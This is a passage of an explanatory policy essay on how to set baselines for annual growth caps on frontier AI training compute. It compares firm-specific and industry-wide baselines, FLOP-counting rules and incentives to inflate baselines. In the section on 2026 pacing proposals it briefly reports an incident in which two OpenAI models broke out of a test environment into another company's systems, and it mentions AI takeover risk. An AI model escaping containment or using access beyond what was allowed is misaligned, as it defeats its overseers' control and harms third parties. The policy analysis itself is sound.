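# Firm-specific and industry-wide baselines for caps on the growth of frontier AI training compute

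## What a compute growth cap is and why it needs a baseline

To train a large AI model, thousands of specialized chips perform arithmetic for weeks or months. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations they perform. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Engineers write these totals as powers of ten, so a training run of 1e26 FLOP takes 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so that run is two orders of magnitude larger than a run of 1e24 FLOP.

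The size of a training run depends on the number of chips, their maximum speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and how long they run. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, gives the example of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip that can perform about 1e15 operations per second. A hundred H100s running at 30% of full speed for two months perform roughly 1e23 operations.

A growth cap limits the factor by which permitted training compute may rise each year. If the factor is 2, the largest permitted run doubles each year, and this growth can continue indefinitely. A fixed ceiling, such as the limit of 1e27 FLOP in an example rule from the policy essay Keep the Future Human, lets runs grow at any speed until they reach a set size. The appeal of a growth cap is that developers can keep improving their models while researchers and regulators get more time between generations.

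A growth factor alone does not tell any developer what it may do. It has to multiply some amount of compute, and that amount is the baseline:

permitted training compute = growth factor × baseline

The baseline might be the developer's own largest past training run, the largest run anyone has done, or an amount of compute that a regulator sets. These can differ greatly because training runs vary so much in size.

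### How large real runs are and how fast they grow

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: four to six), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated November 5). This means compute has doubled every 5.2 months, or grown by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, for a total increase of roughly 10,000-fold. In its work on training runs, Epoch AI counts a language model as frontier if it was among the five largest by compute when it came out. Most other people use the word loosely for the most capable current models.

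A growth cap of 2 would be a severe restraint compared with the trend of fivefold annual growth. Over three years, the size of a training run could grow by a factor of at most 8, instead of 125. A tenfold increase would take more than three years instead of about seventeen months.

Training compute may not keep growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that larger projects take longer to prepare, since a developer can rent a small number of chips almost at once but needs one to three years for a very large data center and four to five for a new chip factory. Its best guess was that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. It expected training runs to keep up the fivefold pace for perhaps one or two more years, as developers devoted a larger fraction of their chips to training. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold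 a year. If training runs slowed to that rate, a growth cap of 2 would make them a fifth smaller after one year than they would otherwise have been, compared with 60% smaller at the fivefold rate. Growth also differs from firm to firm. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the yearly increase in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, so the same cap would constrain Anthropic more.

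The sizes of individual runs are harder to establish because the leading developers publish little about them. Most of the figures below come from a list of models above 1e25 FLOP that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025. The figure for Grok 4 comes from a later Epoch summary, which still listed it as the largest known run in September 2026. For each developer, the table shows the largest run for which Epoch gave a figure.

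| Developer | Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's label for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Grok 4 | 5e26 | approximate |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5e26 | speculative |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 6.4e25 | low-precision |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2e25 | high-precision, but preliminary |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0e25 | low-precision |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6e25 | low-precision |
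| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | 2.5e25 | high-precision |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1e25 | low-precision |

A growth factor of 2 would permit a run of 1e27 FLOP if the baseline were Grok 4, but only about 1.3e26 if it were GPT-4.5. The choice of baseline alone changes the limit nearly eightfold, which is equivalent to almost three years of growth at the permitted rate.

The table is not a reliable ranking of developers in late 2026. Epoch had no figure for several larger or newer models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and if the fivefold trend had continued, somebody would have trained a model about six times its size by September 2026. A developer may have done so without announcing it, or developers may have found better uses for their chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes heavy spending on experiments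 and on more efficient algorithms, and notes that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Nobody outside the companies can therefore say with confidence how large the largest run is today, and the developer with the largest run may not have the best model.

The estimates are also too rough to serve as legal baselines. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch infers training compute from a model's scores on standard tests. For models whose compute Epoch knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The margins in Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* are wider. A "confident" figure is accurate to within a factor of 3, a "likely" one to within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one to within a factor of 30. If a cap allowed compute to double each year, a threefold error would equal more than a year and a half of permitted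 growth, and a thirtyfold error almost five years. A regulator would need the developers' own records and some way to check them.

### Proposals to limit the rate of growth

An early version of the idea appears in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), which describes how the company hoped to approach artificial general intelligence, meaning systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote that the most advanced efforts might at some point need to agree to limit "the rate of growth of compute used for creating new ..." This describes a growth cap and identifies who would be subject to it, but it does not specify a baseline. Each company could have limited its growth relative to its own past compute, or all of them could have stayed within some multiple of the leader's compute. OpenAI also did not explain how the agreement would treat a company that later wanted to join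 the most advanced group.

Three months later, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested that the leading developers could agree, with the backing of a new international organization, to limit the growth of AI capability at the frontier to a certain rate per year. This limit was on capability instead of compute, and capability is much harder to measure. The words "at the frontier" suggest a common reference for the whole industry, but it is then unclear whether a company two years behind could catch up as quickly as it liked. The paper also proposed leaving companies free to build models below a significant capability threshold without licenses or audits, so the limit would not have applied to small developers.

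Interest in the subject revived strongly in the summer of 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it followed an incident in which two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The signers were also worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of designing their successors. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, later counted more than 1,300 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the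 statement.

The letter gives rule-writers very little to work with. It names no quantity, rate or starting point, probably because a more specific text would have attracted fewer signatures. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is more specific. It defines pacing as regulating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs that exceed a stated level of capability. This definition concerns the date at which anyone in the country reaches that level and doesn't take any particular firm's past into account.

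Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had signed the letter, and in September he published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). It proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress," and that governments then seek worldwide agreement. He stressed that pacing does not mean halting training. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Amodei suggested two ways to pace: limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research, or blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. A limit on research compute raises the question of a baseline, because the limit could be an absolute amount, a multiple of what each company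 used before, or a share of the compute it has. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, chose a share and modeled a cap of 15%.

By the end of November, Amodei had come to favor thresholds. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation based on five principles, two of which concern speed. The law would block models that cross a capability threshold without adequate safeguards, and it would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. According to Parekh, the reason to prefer thresholds to compute limits is that thresholds reward companies for making models safer, while compute limits only slow companies down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagreed and argued for caps on research compute. OpenAI's *People must remain in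 control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

A threshold is a fixed level, so it needs no baseline. A waiting period does need one, because the Amodei passage that Lifland quotes applies it to a model with "significantly greater capabilities" without making clear whether the comparison is with the company's own previous model or with the best model in the industry. A company that is only catching up would have to wait under the first reading but not under the second, which would affect only the leader. OpenAI left the same question open in 2023, and it remains unresolved after three years of debate, although both the quantity and the mechanism under discussion have changed.

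### No growth cap is in force

As of early December 2026, no government has enacted a growth cap on training compute. The compute figures in law are fixed thresholds that trigger duties. The 2024 edition of Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* lists the main ones as 1e25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 1e26 FLOP in the U.S. executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025. A developer that crosses such a threshold has to report to the authorities, but there is no limit on the size of its next training run.

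American agencies may not have the power to impose a growth cap under existing law. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog wrote in August 2026 that no federal statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability caps, and that agencies have only the powers that statutes give them. A blog comment is weak evidence on a point of law, but nothing in the accounts from later that year contradicts it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained in November that no one knows what pacing means or how to implement it, and he expected policymakers to adopt a flawed version if nobody worked out a better one first. Parekh describes Senate Democrats as still preparing comprehensive AI legislation for the Congress that meets in January 2027.

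Companies have voluntarily adopted a different kind of restraint. Lifland reports that Anthropic has delayed a training run by six weeks and is trying out a 14-day waiting period. Both measures affect timing, but neither limits the size of its training runs. Anyone drafting a growth cap now therefore has no precedent in AI to copy. The closest experience comes from emissions trading, where European regulators spent years deciding how much weight to give each polluter's past emissions.

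### Five baselines, three tests and an example

There are five main candidates for the quantity on which a growth cap rests:

- Own-baseline cap: each developer's limit is a multiple of its own largest past run.
- Shared-frontier cap: all developers have the same limit, a multiple of the largest run by any of them.
- Common schedule: all developers have the same limit, which rises along a path fixed in advance, whatever they do.
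- Benchmark: each developer's limit depends on its output, at a standard amount of compute per unit that is the same for all.
- Auction: the regulator sets a growing total for the industry and sells allowances, which are permits to use a stated amount of compute.

A rule-writer can compare firm-specific and industry-wide baselines on three points. One is how well they resist baseline inflation, in which a company raises its measured quantity before or during the baseline period to get a larger cap later. Companies usually learn about a regulation well before it takes effect. If a bigger training run this year raises a developer's limit for years afterwards, the developer has a reason to train a model it would not otherwise have trained, and the cap speeds up the growth it was meant to slow.

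Another is entrenchment, the degree to which a rule preserves the lead of whoever is ahead when it takes effect. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that the executive calling for a slower race, Amodei, runs the company that is winning it, and asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. The concern applies even if Amodei is sincere. But a compute baseline favors companies with large past training runs, and the largest known run is xAI's, which complicates the charge a little. Which incumbent gains depends on the quantity and date the rule-writer picks for the baseline.

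The last is entry, which concerns how large a first serious run the rule allows a new entrant, and whether that entrant could ever catch up with the leaders. A new entrant is a developer with no qualifying run, or only a small one, in the baseline period. Entry and entrenchment overlap but are different, since a rule might keep two established rivals close together and still shut out everyone else.

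An invented industry of three developers illustrates the comparison. Developer A's largest run is 1e27 FLOP, B's is a fifth of that (2e26), C's is a hundredth (1e25), and the permitted growth is a factor of 2 a year. These sizes are plausible. A's run is twice the size of Grok 4's, and the largest data center that Epoch AI knows of, with computing capacity equal to 1.5 million H100 chips, could complete it in about four weeks at 30% of full speed. B's run is slightly larger than Epoch's estimate for Claude Opus 4. C's run is at the threshold in the EU's AI Act and is about half of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Growth by a factor of 2 is 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, less than half the rate at which frontier training runs have grown since 2020.

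## Deciding what quantity to cap

A growth factor can apply to different measures of compute. The three-developer example has so far used a run cap, which limits the size of a single training run. A regulator could instead use a pool cap, which limits the total compute a developer uses for training in a year, including experiments, failed attempts and small models. It could also use a share cap, which limits the fraction of a developer's compute that goes to making models more capable and leaves the rest for customers and safety research. The regulator needs to choose among these caps before choosing a baseline, because some baselines make sense for only one of them.

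### Runs and pools

Permitting one firm to do a large training run doesn't reduce what its rivals can be permitted to do. If a regulator lets A train a model with 2e27 FLOP, it can give B and C the same permission the next day without increasing the size of the largest permitted model. Run permits are therefore not scarce, and the regulator has no reason to auction them. C could perhaps buy A's higher limit, but the regulator could have granted C the same limit without lowering A's. Run permits would have a natural price only if the regulator also restricted their number, which would turn the system into a pool.

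When developers share a pool, any compute one of them uses is unavailable to the others. Suppose each of the three developers did a single run last year, and together they used 1.21e27 FLOP. A growth factor of 2 then gives a pool of 2.42e27 FLOP this year. If A takes 2e27 of it, B and C have 4.2e26 left to divide. This scarcity gives allowances a value, so it makes sense to ask who should get them free and who should have to bid for them.

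But a pool does not limit the largest run. A developer that bought all the allowances could put them into one run of 2.42e27 FLOP, 2.4 times A's record, although the pool had only doubled. The gap could be much wider in practice, since developers also spend compute on experiments. If A's record run took a fifth of the 5e27 FLOP that A used that year, doubling A's total would allow a run ten times as large as its record if A used all its compute for that run. A would probably keep some experiments, because they teach it how to train the model well, but the pool cap would not require it to. A cap on individual runs would not limit total compute, since A could train as many models of 2e27 FLOP as its chips allow and experiment without limit.

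A rule can cap both total compute and individual runs. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on total research and development compute, a progressive tax below that cap, and a separate cap on individual runs as a backstop against evasion. Each cap needs a baseline, and the two baselines can differ. For example, the cap on individual runs could be set relative to the largest run in the industry, while developers bid for shares of the total compute allowed.

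### Capping the share that goes to research

The most detailed proposals of 2026 concern the shares of compute that companies devote to different uses. In August the AI Futures Project suggested that the U.S. government require frontier companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for transparent safety research, meaning that they publish the code and results. This would leave at most 5% for capabilities research.

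The publication requirement exists because regulators would find it very hard to tell safety research from capabilities research. A company that used the compute set aside for published research to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. But companies may keep their best code out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real models. The AI Futures Project therefore proposed starting the safety minimum at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raising it once the arrangement worked.

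The customer minimum has a loophole too. A company could sell access to an outside firm, let that firm use the model to generate training data, and buy the data back. Under the proposed remedy, companies would stop buying AI-generated data and stop training on customer data, and auditors inside each company would check that they had. When the AI Futures Project modeled the minimums, it assumed that safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, so the effective limit was nearer 10%.

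The November plan by Larsen and Dean replaces the two minimums with a single cap of 15% on capabilities research. They illustrate the kind of shift they want with an example company, here at a setting of 20%:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer work later used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
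| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The starting point is realistic, because Gan (2026) reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that, according to one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI self-improvement, by a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up a more durable regime. They published quickly and are not very confident in any detail, so the delay could be much shorter or longer.

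One reason the delay isn't longer is that research slows less than its compute does. In Gan's model, the pace of research at a given level of capability is proportional to a power of the compute spent on it:

pace ∝ (research share × total compute)^ε

With ε = 1/2, the value in Gan's main scenario, halving the share leaves 71% of the pace. Cutting it from 66% to 15% removes more than three-quarters of the research compute but leaves 48% of the pace. The AI Futures Project itself also observed in August that a constant percentage gains most of its extra time while AIs are still relatively weak, when the time is worth less.

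A share cap may look as if it needs no baseline, but it has one:

permitted research compute = permitted share × the company's own total compute

Under a share cap, the baseline is the company's stock of chips, and the growth factor is the rate at which it acquires more. The cap cuts capabilities research once, then lets it grow as fast as the company can buy or rent chips. A company that reduced the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 66% to 15% would need 4.4 times its original compute to return to its old amount of research. That would take about nineteen months if its stock grew 2.5-fold a year, or about thirteen if it doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario. After that, the company would do more capabilities research than before the cap, and the amount would keep rising.

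Capping the percentage of compute that companies use for research also preserves the leaders' advantage. If company A has five times as many chips as company B, it has five times B's research compute whether the share is 66% or 15%. The AI Futures Project says that a compute-based slowdown would apply to all frontier companies equally and so would be hard to turn against a company the government disliked, but equal percentages would still leave companies with different amounts of research compute.

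Any company can inflate its baseline in a new way here, by adding chips to raise its limit. If idle chips count toward the total, as in the example above, the company does not need customers for them.

A share cap does not limit the largest run either. Fifteen percent of a year's work by a data center with computing capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s, running at 30% of full speed, is about 2.1e27 FLOP, or twice A's record. How soon A could finish such a run depends on whether the regulator averages the share over a year or a shorter period. With a yearly average, A could use the whole data center for the run for eight weeks and serve customers for the rest of the year. If the cap applied to every two-week period separately, the run would take all year.

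### Disclosure and audit

None of this works unless outsiders can see how companies use their chips. Larsen and Dean propose a procedure in four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip, the person or account responsible and, depending on the job, the model and data involved.
2. It converts the chip-hours to a common unit, uses AI and human reviewers to classify each job as capabilities work or something else, and estimates how much compute was idle.
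3. It publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 non-capabilities projects drawn at random in proportion to their compute.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The company would at first publish its disclosures through the safety framework required by SB 53, California's frontier AI law. Larsen and Dean want the disclosures moved as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports, so that executives have reason to check the numbers themselves.

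They do not think this basic procedure would withstand a company determined to cheat, but they argue that with additional measures auditors could hold the error to about 6% even under strong adversarial pressure. Nobody has yet tried this on a company with a binding cap. The size of the problem also depends on what the 6% refers to. If it is 6% of the reported figure, a company that reports 15% is between about 14% and 16%. If it is six percentage points of total compute, the company could be at 21%, two-fifths over a 15% limit.

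The weakest part is deciding which work counts as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean include anything that improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety, and admit that there are many edge cases. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary is too fuzzy for a definition to track what improves models. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research escape, and they note that a regulator could count everything a company does. That would be easy to enforce, but companies would lose the freedom to spend their remaining compute on safety.

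A run cap avoids the classification problem, but auditors still need to see all of a company's chips, because checking only the announced training run would not reveal an unannounced one. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can defeat almost any limit on AI research either by misleading auditors about the chips they can see or by doing the forbidden work on chips they don't know about.

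### Counting the operations

Caps on runs and pools depend on a count of FLOP, and the rules for counting can move a baseline by more than a year's permitted growth. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, recommends that developers count all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. It recommends leaving out operations repeated only to save memory, and the training of versions that are later discarded. It also accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%.

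The Forum wrote these conventions for reporting thresholds, and some suit a growth cap better than others. A 5% error equals less than a month of growth if the cap doubles each year. Leaving out discarded versions is reasonable for a run cap, since that work does not go into the final model, but it would exempt much of the experimentation that a pool cap is supposed to limit.

The Forum also accepts two ways of calculating the total. A developer can put the details of the model into a formula, or it can multiply the chip-days it used by the chips' peak speed. If the chips run at 30% of their peak speed, the second method gives a total 3.3 times higher. Under a cap that lets compute double each year, a developer that used chip-days for its baseline and the formula for its later runs would gain the equivalent of more than twenty months of growth from the change of method alone. A growth cap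 therefore has to require the same method for both.

#### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict a vast amount of text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommended counting only pretraining compute. They reasoned that the known statistical relationships between compute and performance concerned pretraining, and that later stages usually added only about 1% to the compute (14% in the largest case they knew of). Other firms also often fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so including that compute would mean recounting the total after each round.

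That advice is now out of date. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. The two predicted text about equally well after pretraining, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, the error in a model's predictions of text, does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. A compute cap that counted only pretraining would create the same incentive.

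Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, which Heim and Koessler quote, defines training compute more broadly, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. A growth cap should use a similar definition, and regulators would then have to recount the compute used in old runs the same way before using them as baselines.

#### Earlier models and distillation

Developers often start from a model they already have. Suppose the limit is 2e27 FLOP per run, and A trains a model to that limit, then continues training it in two more runs of 2e27 FLOP each. The final model has used 6e27 FLOP, although no single run exceeded the limit. Counting compute cumulatively, as Recital 111 does, closes this loophole but can create another. C could download a model that someone else had trained with 1e26 FLOP, train it slightly further, and claim a baseline ten times its own largest run. Compute inherited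 from another developer should therefore count toward C's limit but not toward its baseline.

Systems made of several models pose a similar difficulty. If a developer joins models and trains them further, the Frontier Model Forum would count them as one model, with all their compute. It would count models separately if they only work side by side. A developer at its limit could then build a stronger system from several models, each of permitted size.

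Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, is harder to deal with. Counting the compute that generated those outputs misses the far larger amount that went into the stronger model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers distillation as a way for companies with little compute to stay competitive, noting that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. The AI Futures Project believes much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Such developers are less far behind than their FLOP counts suggest, and an own-baseline cap would hold them to a small limit that understates what they can build.

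#### Rented compute and different chips

Compute has to count toward the firm that uses the chips, not the firm that owns them. Otherwise OpenAI, which reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term contracts according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, would have a tiny baseline, and its cloud providers would have huge baselines for models they did not train. This rule still does not cover work that contractors do on their own chips. Larsen and Dean list such work among the attacks that worry them most, partly because it can happen without anyone intending to deceive the auditors.

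Chips also differ in speed and design. Analysts often convert them to H100-equivalents, which Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, defines by processing performance relative to an Nvidia H100. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* objects that an operation on some designs does meaningfully more work per unit of data than one on an ordinary graphics chip, so their speeds are in different units. This matters most for a share cap. A company could do its research on chips that the conversion table underrates and serve customers on chips that it overrates, and so report a research share of 15% when the true share is higher. Larsen and Dean would make companies publish their conversion ratios. The problem affects a run cap less, because a developer can calculate the number of operations from the model's design, whatever chips it used.

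### Why algorithmic progress loosens the cap

A cap in FLOP limits how many operations developers perform, but they also keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Researchers account for both with effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a cap lets compute per run double each year while efficiency triples, effective compute grows sixfold each year. To limit that growth to a doubling, the regulator would have to shrink the largest permitted run by a third every year.

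Heim and Koessler expected in 2024 that algorithmic progress would weaken compute thresholds gradually, but recent data suggest it may weaken them faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Since early 2026, the models' prediction error on a fixed set of code has fallen about seven times faster than from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs could explain some of this acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes one observer who thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research, but this is an opinion, not a measurement.

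A run cap may even speed up algorithmic progress, since developers can use chips for experiments that they cannot use for a larger run. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe how companies under a limit on pretraining performance could keep discovering better algorithms and store them. Others might steal the discoveries, or a company might use them all at once when the limit loosened and return close to the original trend. A share cap also restrains experiments, but it leaves a company with a large stock of chips that it could switch back to research.

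How much a cap slows algorithmic progress depends on how much that progress needs compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithmic progress comes from experiments. On that assumption, halving the growth rate of training and experimental compute also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Lowering the growth factor from 5 to 2 for both training and experimental compute would cut the growth rate of the time horizon by 57%. The paper acknowledges that the assumption is contestable, because it rules out AI continuing to improve itself through better software alone. Even if the assumption holds, a cap on training runs that doesn't limit experiments would slow algorithmic progress very little.

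## Capping each developer against its own largest run

Under an own-baseline cap, each developer's limit follows from its own record:

next year's limit = g × the developer's own largest run so far

Here g is the annual growth factor. A developer that uses its whole limit sets a new record, and its next limit is g times that record. After t years at the limit, its largest run is g^t times the one it started with.

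With g = 2, the developers in the example follow these paths if each trains to its limit every year:

| Developer | Largest run now (FLOP) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1e27 | 2e27 | 4e27 | 8e27 |
| B | 2e26 | 4e26 | 8e26 | 1.6e27 |
| C | 1e25 | 2e25 | 4e25 | 8e25 |

A's run is five times B's and a hundred times C's in every column. A developer needs log r / log g years to multiply its record by r, so B reaches A's present record in 2.3 years and C in 6.6 years. A grows at the same rate in the meantime, so these gaps in time also stay constant.

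Slowing every developer by the same factor makes these gaps more than twice as long as they would be at the industry's recent pace. If everyone grew fivefold a year, B would be one year behind A, and C would be 2.9 years behind A.

B cannot close the gap by raising more money or buying more chips. The ratio changes only if one of them trains less than the rule allows. B gains a year if A skips one, and falls another year behind if B skips one. Every developer therefore has a reason to train to its limit each year, even when it has no good use for a model that large. A developer with no past run would have a limit of zero, so the rule also needs special terms for newcomers.

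### What a larger baseline is worth

Suppose a developer would normally enter the cap with a largest run of M, but inflates it to k × M. After t years its limit is g^t × k × M. Without the inflation it would have reached the same limit h years later, where g^h = k. Taking logarithms gives the head start:

h = log k / log g

The result does not depend on t or M. The head start therefore lasts as long as the cap does, and a given multiple gives a large developer the same number of years as it gives a small one.

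| Baseline multiplied by | Head start at g = 1.58 | At g = 2 | At g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.9 years | 0.6 years | 0.3 years |
| 2 | 1.5 years | 1.0 year | 0.4 years |
| 5 | 3.5 years | 2.3 years | 1.0 year |
| 10 | 5.0 years | 3.3 years | 1.4 years |

If the cap lets a developer's largest run grow by a factor of g each year, a developer that doubles its baseline run gains one year of permitted growth at g = 2, a year and a half at g = 1.58 (0.2 orders of magnitude a year), and more than seven years at g = 1.1. Inflating the baseline is therefore more valuable under a tighter cap.

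If all developers double their baselines, none gains on the others, but every limit is twice as high and the frontier reaches each size a year earlier. A developer that doesn't inflate its baseline while its rivals do falls a year behind them. Each therefore has a reason to inflate, regardless of what it expects the others to do, provided it will later have enough chips to reach its limit. A developer whose stock of chips grows more slowly than g will never need the higher limit.

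### What the extra run costs

For illustration, suppose an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 30% of full speed. Doubling A's record, to 2e27 FLOP, would then cost about $3.7 billion. Doubling B's would cost about $740 million, and doubling C's about $37 million.

The leading companies can afford this. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue in August at a rate of over $40 billion a year and cites reports that Anthropic's had reached $65 billion by the end of July. At those rates, Anthropic would take in $3.7 billion in about three weeks and OpenAI in less than five, though both companies have other uses for the money.

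A year's head start could easily be worth more than that. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) quotes Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, as saying that developers recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Ball was complaining about delays to releases, but the same reasoning applies to a lead that a cap protects. A year would cover several of those profitable periods, at least if larger runs still produce better models.

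The real cost may also be well under $3.7 billion. The larger run produces a model that may have some value. A developer that only wanted a high operation count could also use low-precision arithmetic, since many AI chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones and the Frontier Model Forum's convention counts them equally.

Inflating a baseline gains the most time per dollar for the developer that is furthest behind. With the $3.7 billion that A needs to gain one year, C could do its own training run of 2e27 FLOP, which would raise its baseline 200-fold and gain it 7.6 years. But C would have to find the money and the chips. Even the largest data center that Epoch AI knows of would need a little over seven weeks for such a run, and a new one of that size takes years to prepare. If the government gives six months' notice of the cap, the developers that can inflate their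 baselines are mostly those that already control large clusters.

A could go further than doubling. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months are uneconomic. Nine months in that data center would give about 1.1e28 FLOP, almost eleven times A's record and equal to 3.4 years of growth at g = 2. But the nine-month limit applies only if the developer wants a good model for its money. A developer that mainly wants a large baseline could keep training until the baseline period ends, as long as it is willing to take the chips away from customers.

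If a company's limit passes to its new owner in a sale, C could also raise its own limit by buying a struggling developer for its old training run, even if nobody uses the resulting model. Canceling a company's baseline when it is sold would prevent this, but would also penalize companies that merge for ordinary reasons.

### Defenses against inflation

Leicht writes that limits on inputs such as compute are easy to measure and agree to, but "fairly easy to game." A regulator has several ways to make it harder to game a cap based on a developer's own largest run, but each has a drawback.

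The simplest approach is to take baselines from a date before anyone expected the rule. July 28, 2026, when "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, is a reasonable candidate. Few developers would have spent billions of dollars before then on a guess that a cap was coming. If a run was in progress that day, the regulator could count the operations completed by then.

An early date leaves the regulator with outdated figures. At fivefold annual growth, a developer's record from a year ago is a fifth of its record today. Even if the regulator credits it with one year of growth at g = 2, its first limit under the cap is only 80% of its current record. The regulator could credit every developer with fivefold growth instead, but a developer that had stood still for the year would then be credited with growth it never achieved. An early date also works only once, because developers that expect the government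 to reset the baselines later will inflate them before the reset. This is a familiar concern about grandfathering in emissions trading, where companies get free permits in proportion to their past emissions.

Averaging over several years helps only a little, because the latest run dominates an ordinary average. If a developer's largest runs in three successive years were 4, 20 and 100 units, doubling the last one would raise the average from 41 to 75, a factor of 1.8, which still gives the developer a ten-month head start at g = 2. A geometric mean, the cube root of the three runs' product, would rise by a factor of only 1.26, reducing the head start to four months.

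But the geometric mean of 4, 20 and 100 is 20, so the regulator would have to multiply it by five to get back to the developer's actual size. The same correction would be wrong for companies that had grown at other rates. A developer that had doubled each year, from 25 to 50 to 100, would get a baseline of 250, while one that had grown tenfold each year, from 1 to 10 to 100, would get 50, even though both have the same record today. The averaging would put the fast-growing company 2.3 years behind the slow one, and fast growers are likely to include the newer companies.

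Another option is to discount outliers, for example by counting a new run only up to five times the developer's previous record. This stops the most extreme inflation of the baseline, but a developer that had meant to double its record could still increase it fivefold instead, gaining 1.3 years of growth at g = 2. A lower multiple would limit that developer, but also honest ones following the industry's recent trend. The regulator could instead use each developer's second-largest run, so that inflating the baseline takes two oversized runs. But if a developer trains one big model a year, this would set its baseline at last year's run.

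#### Auditing whether the run was real

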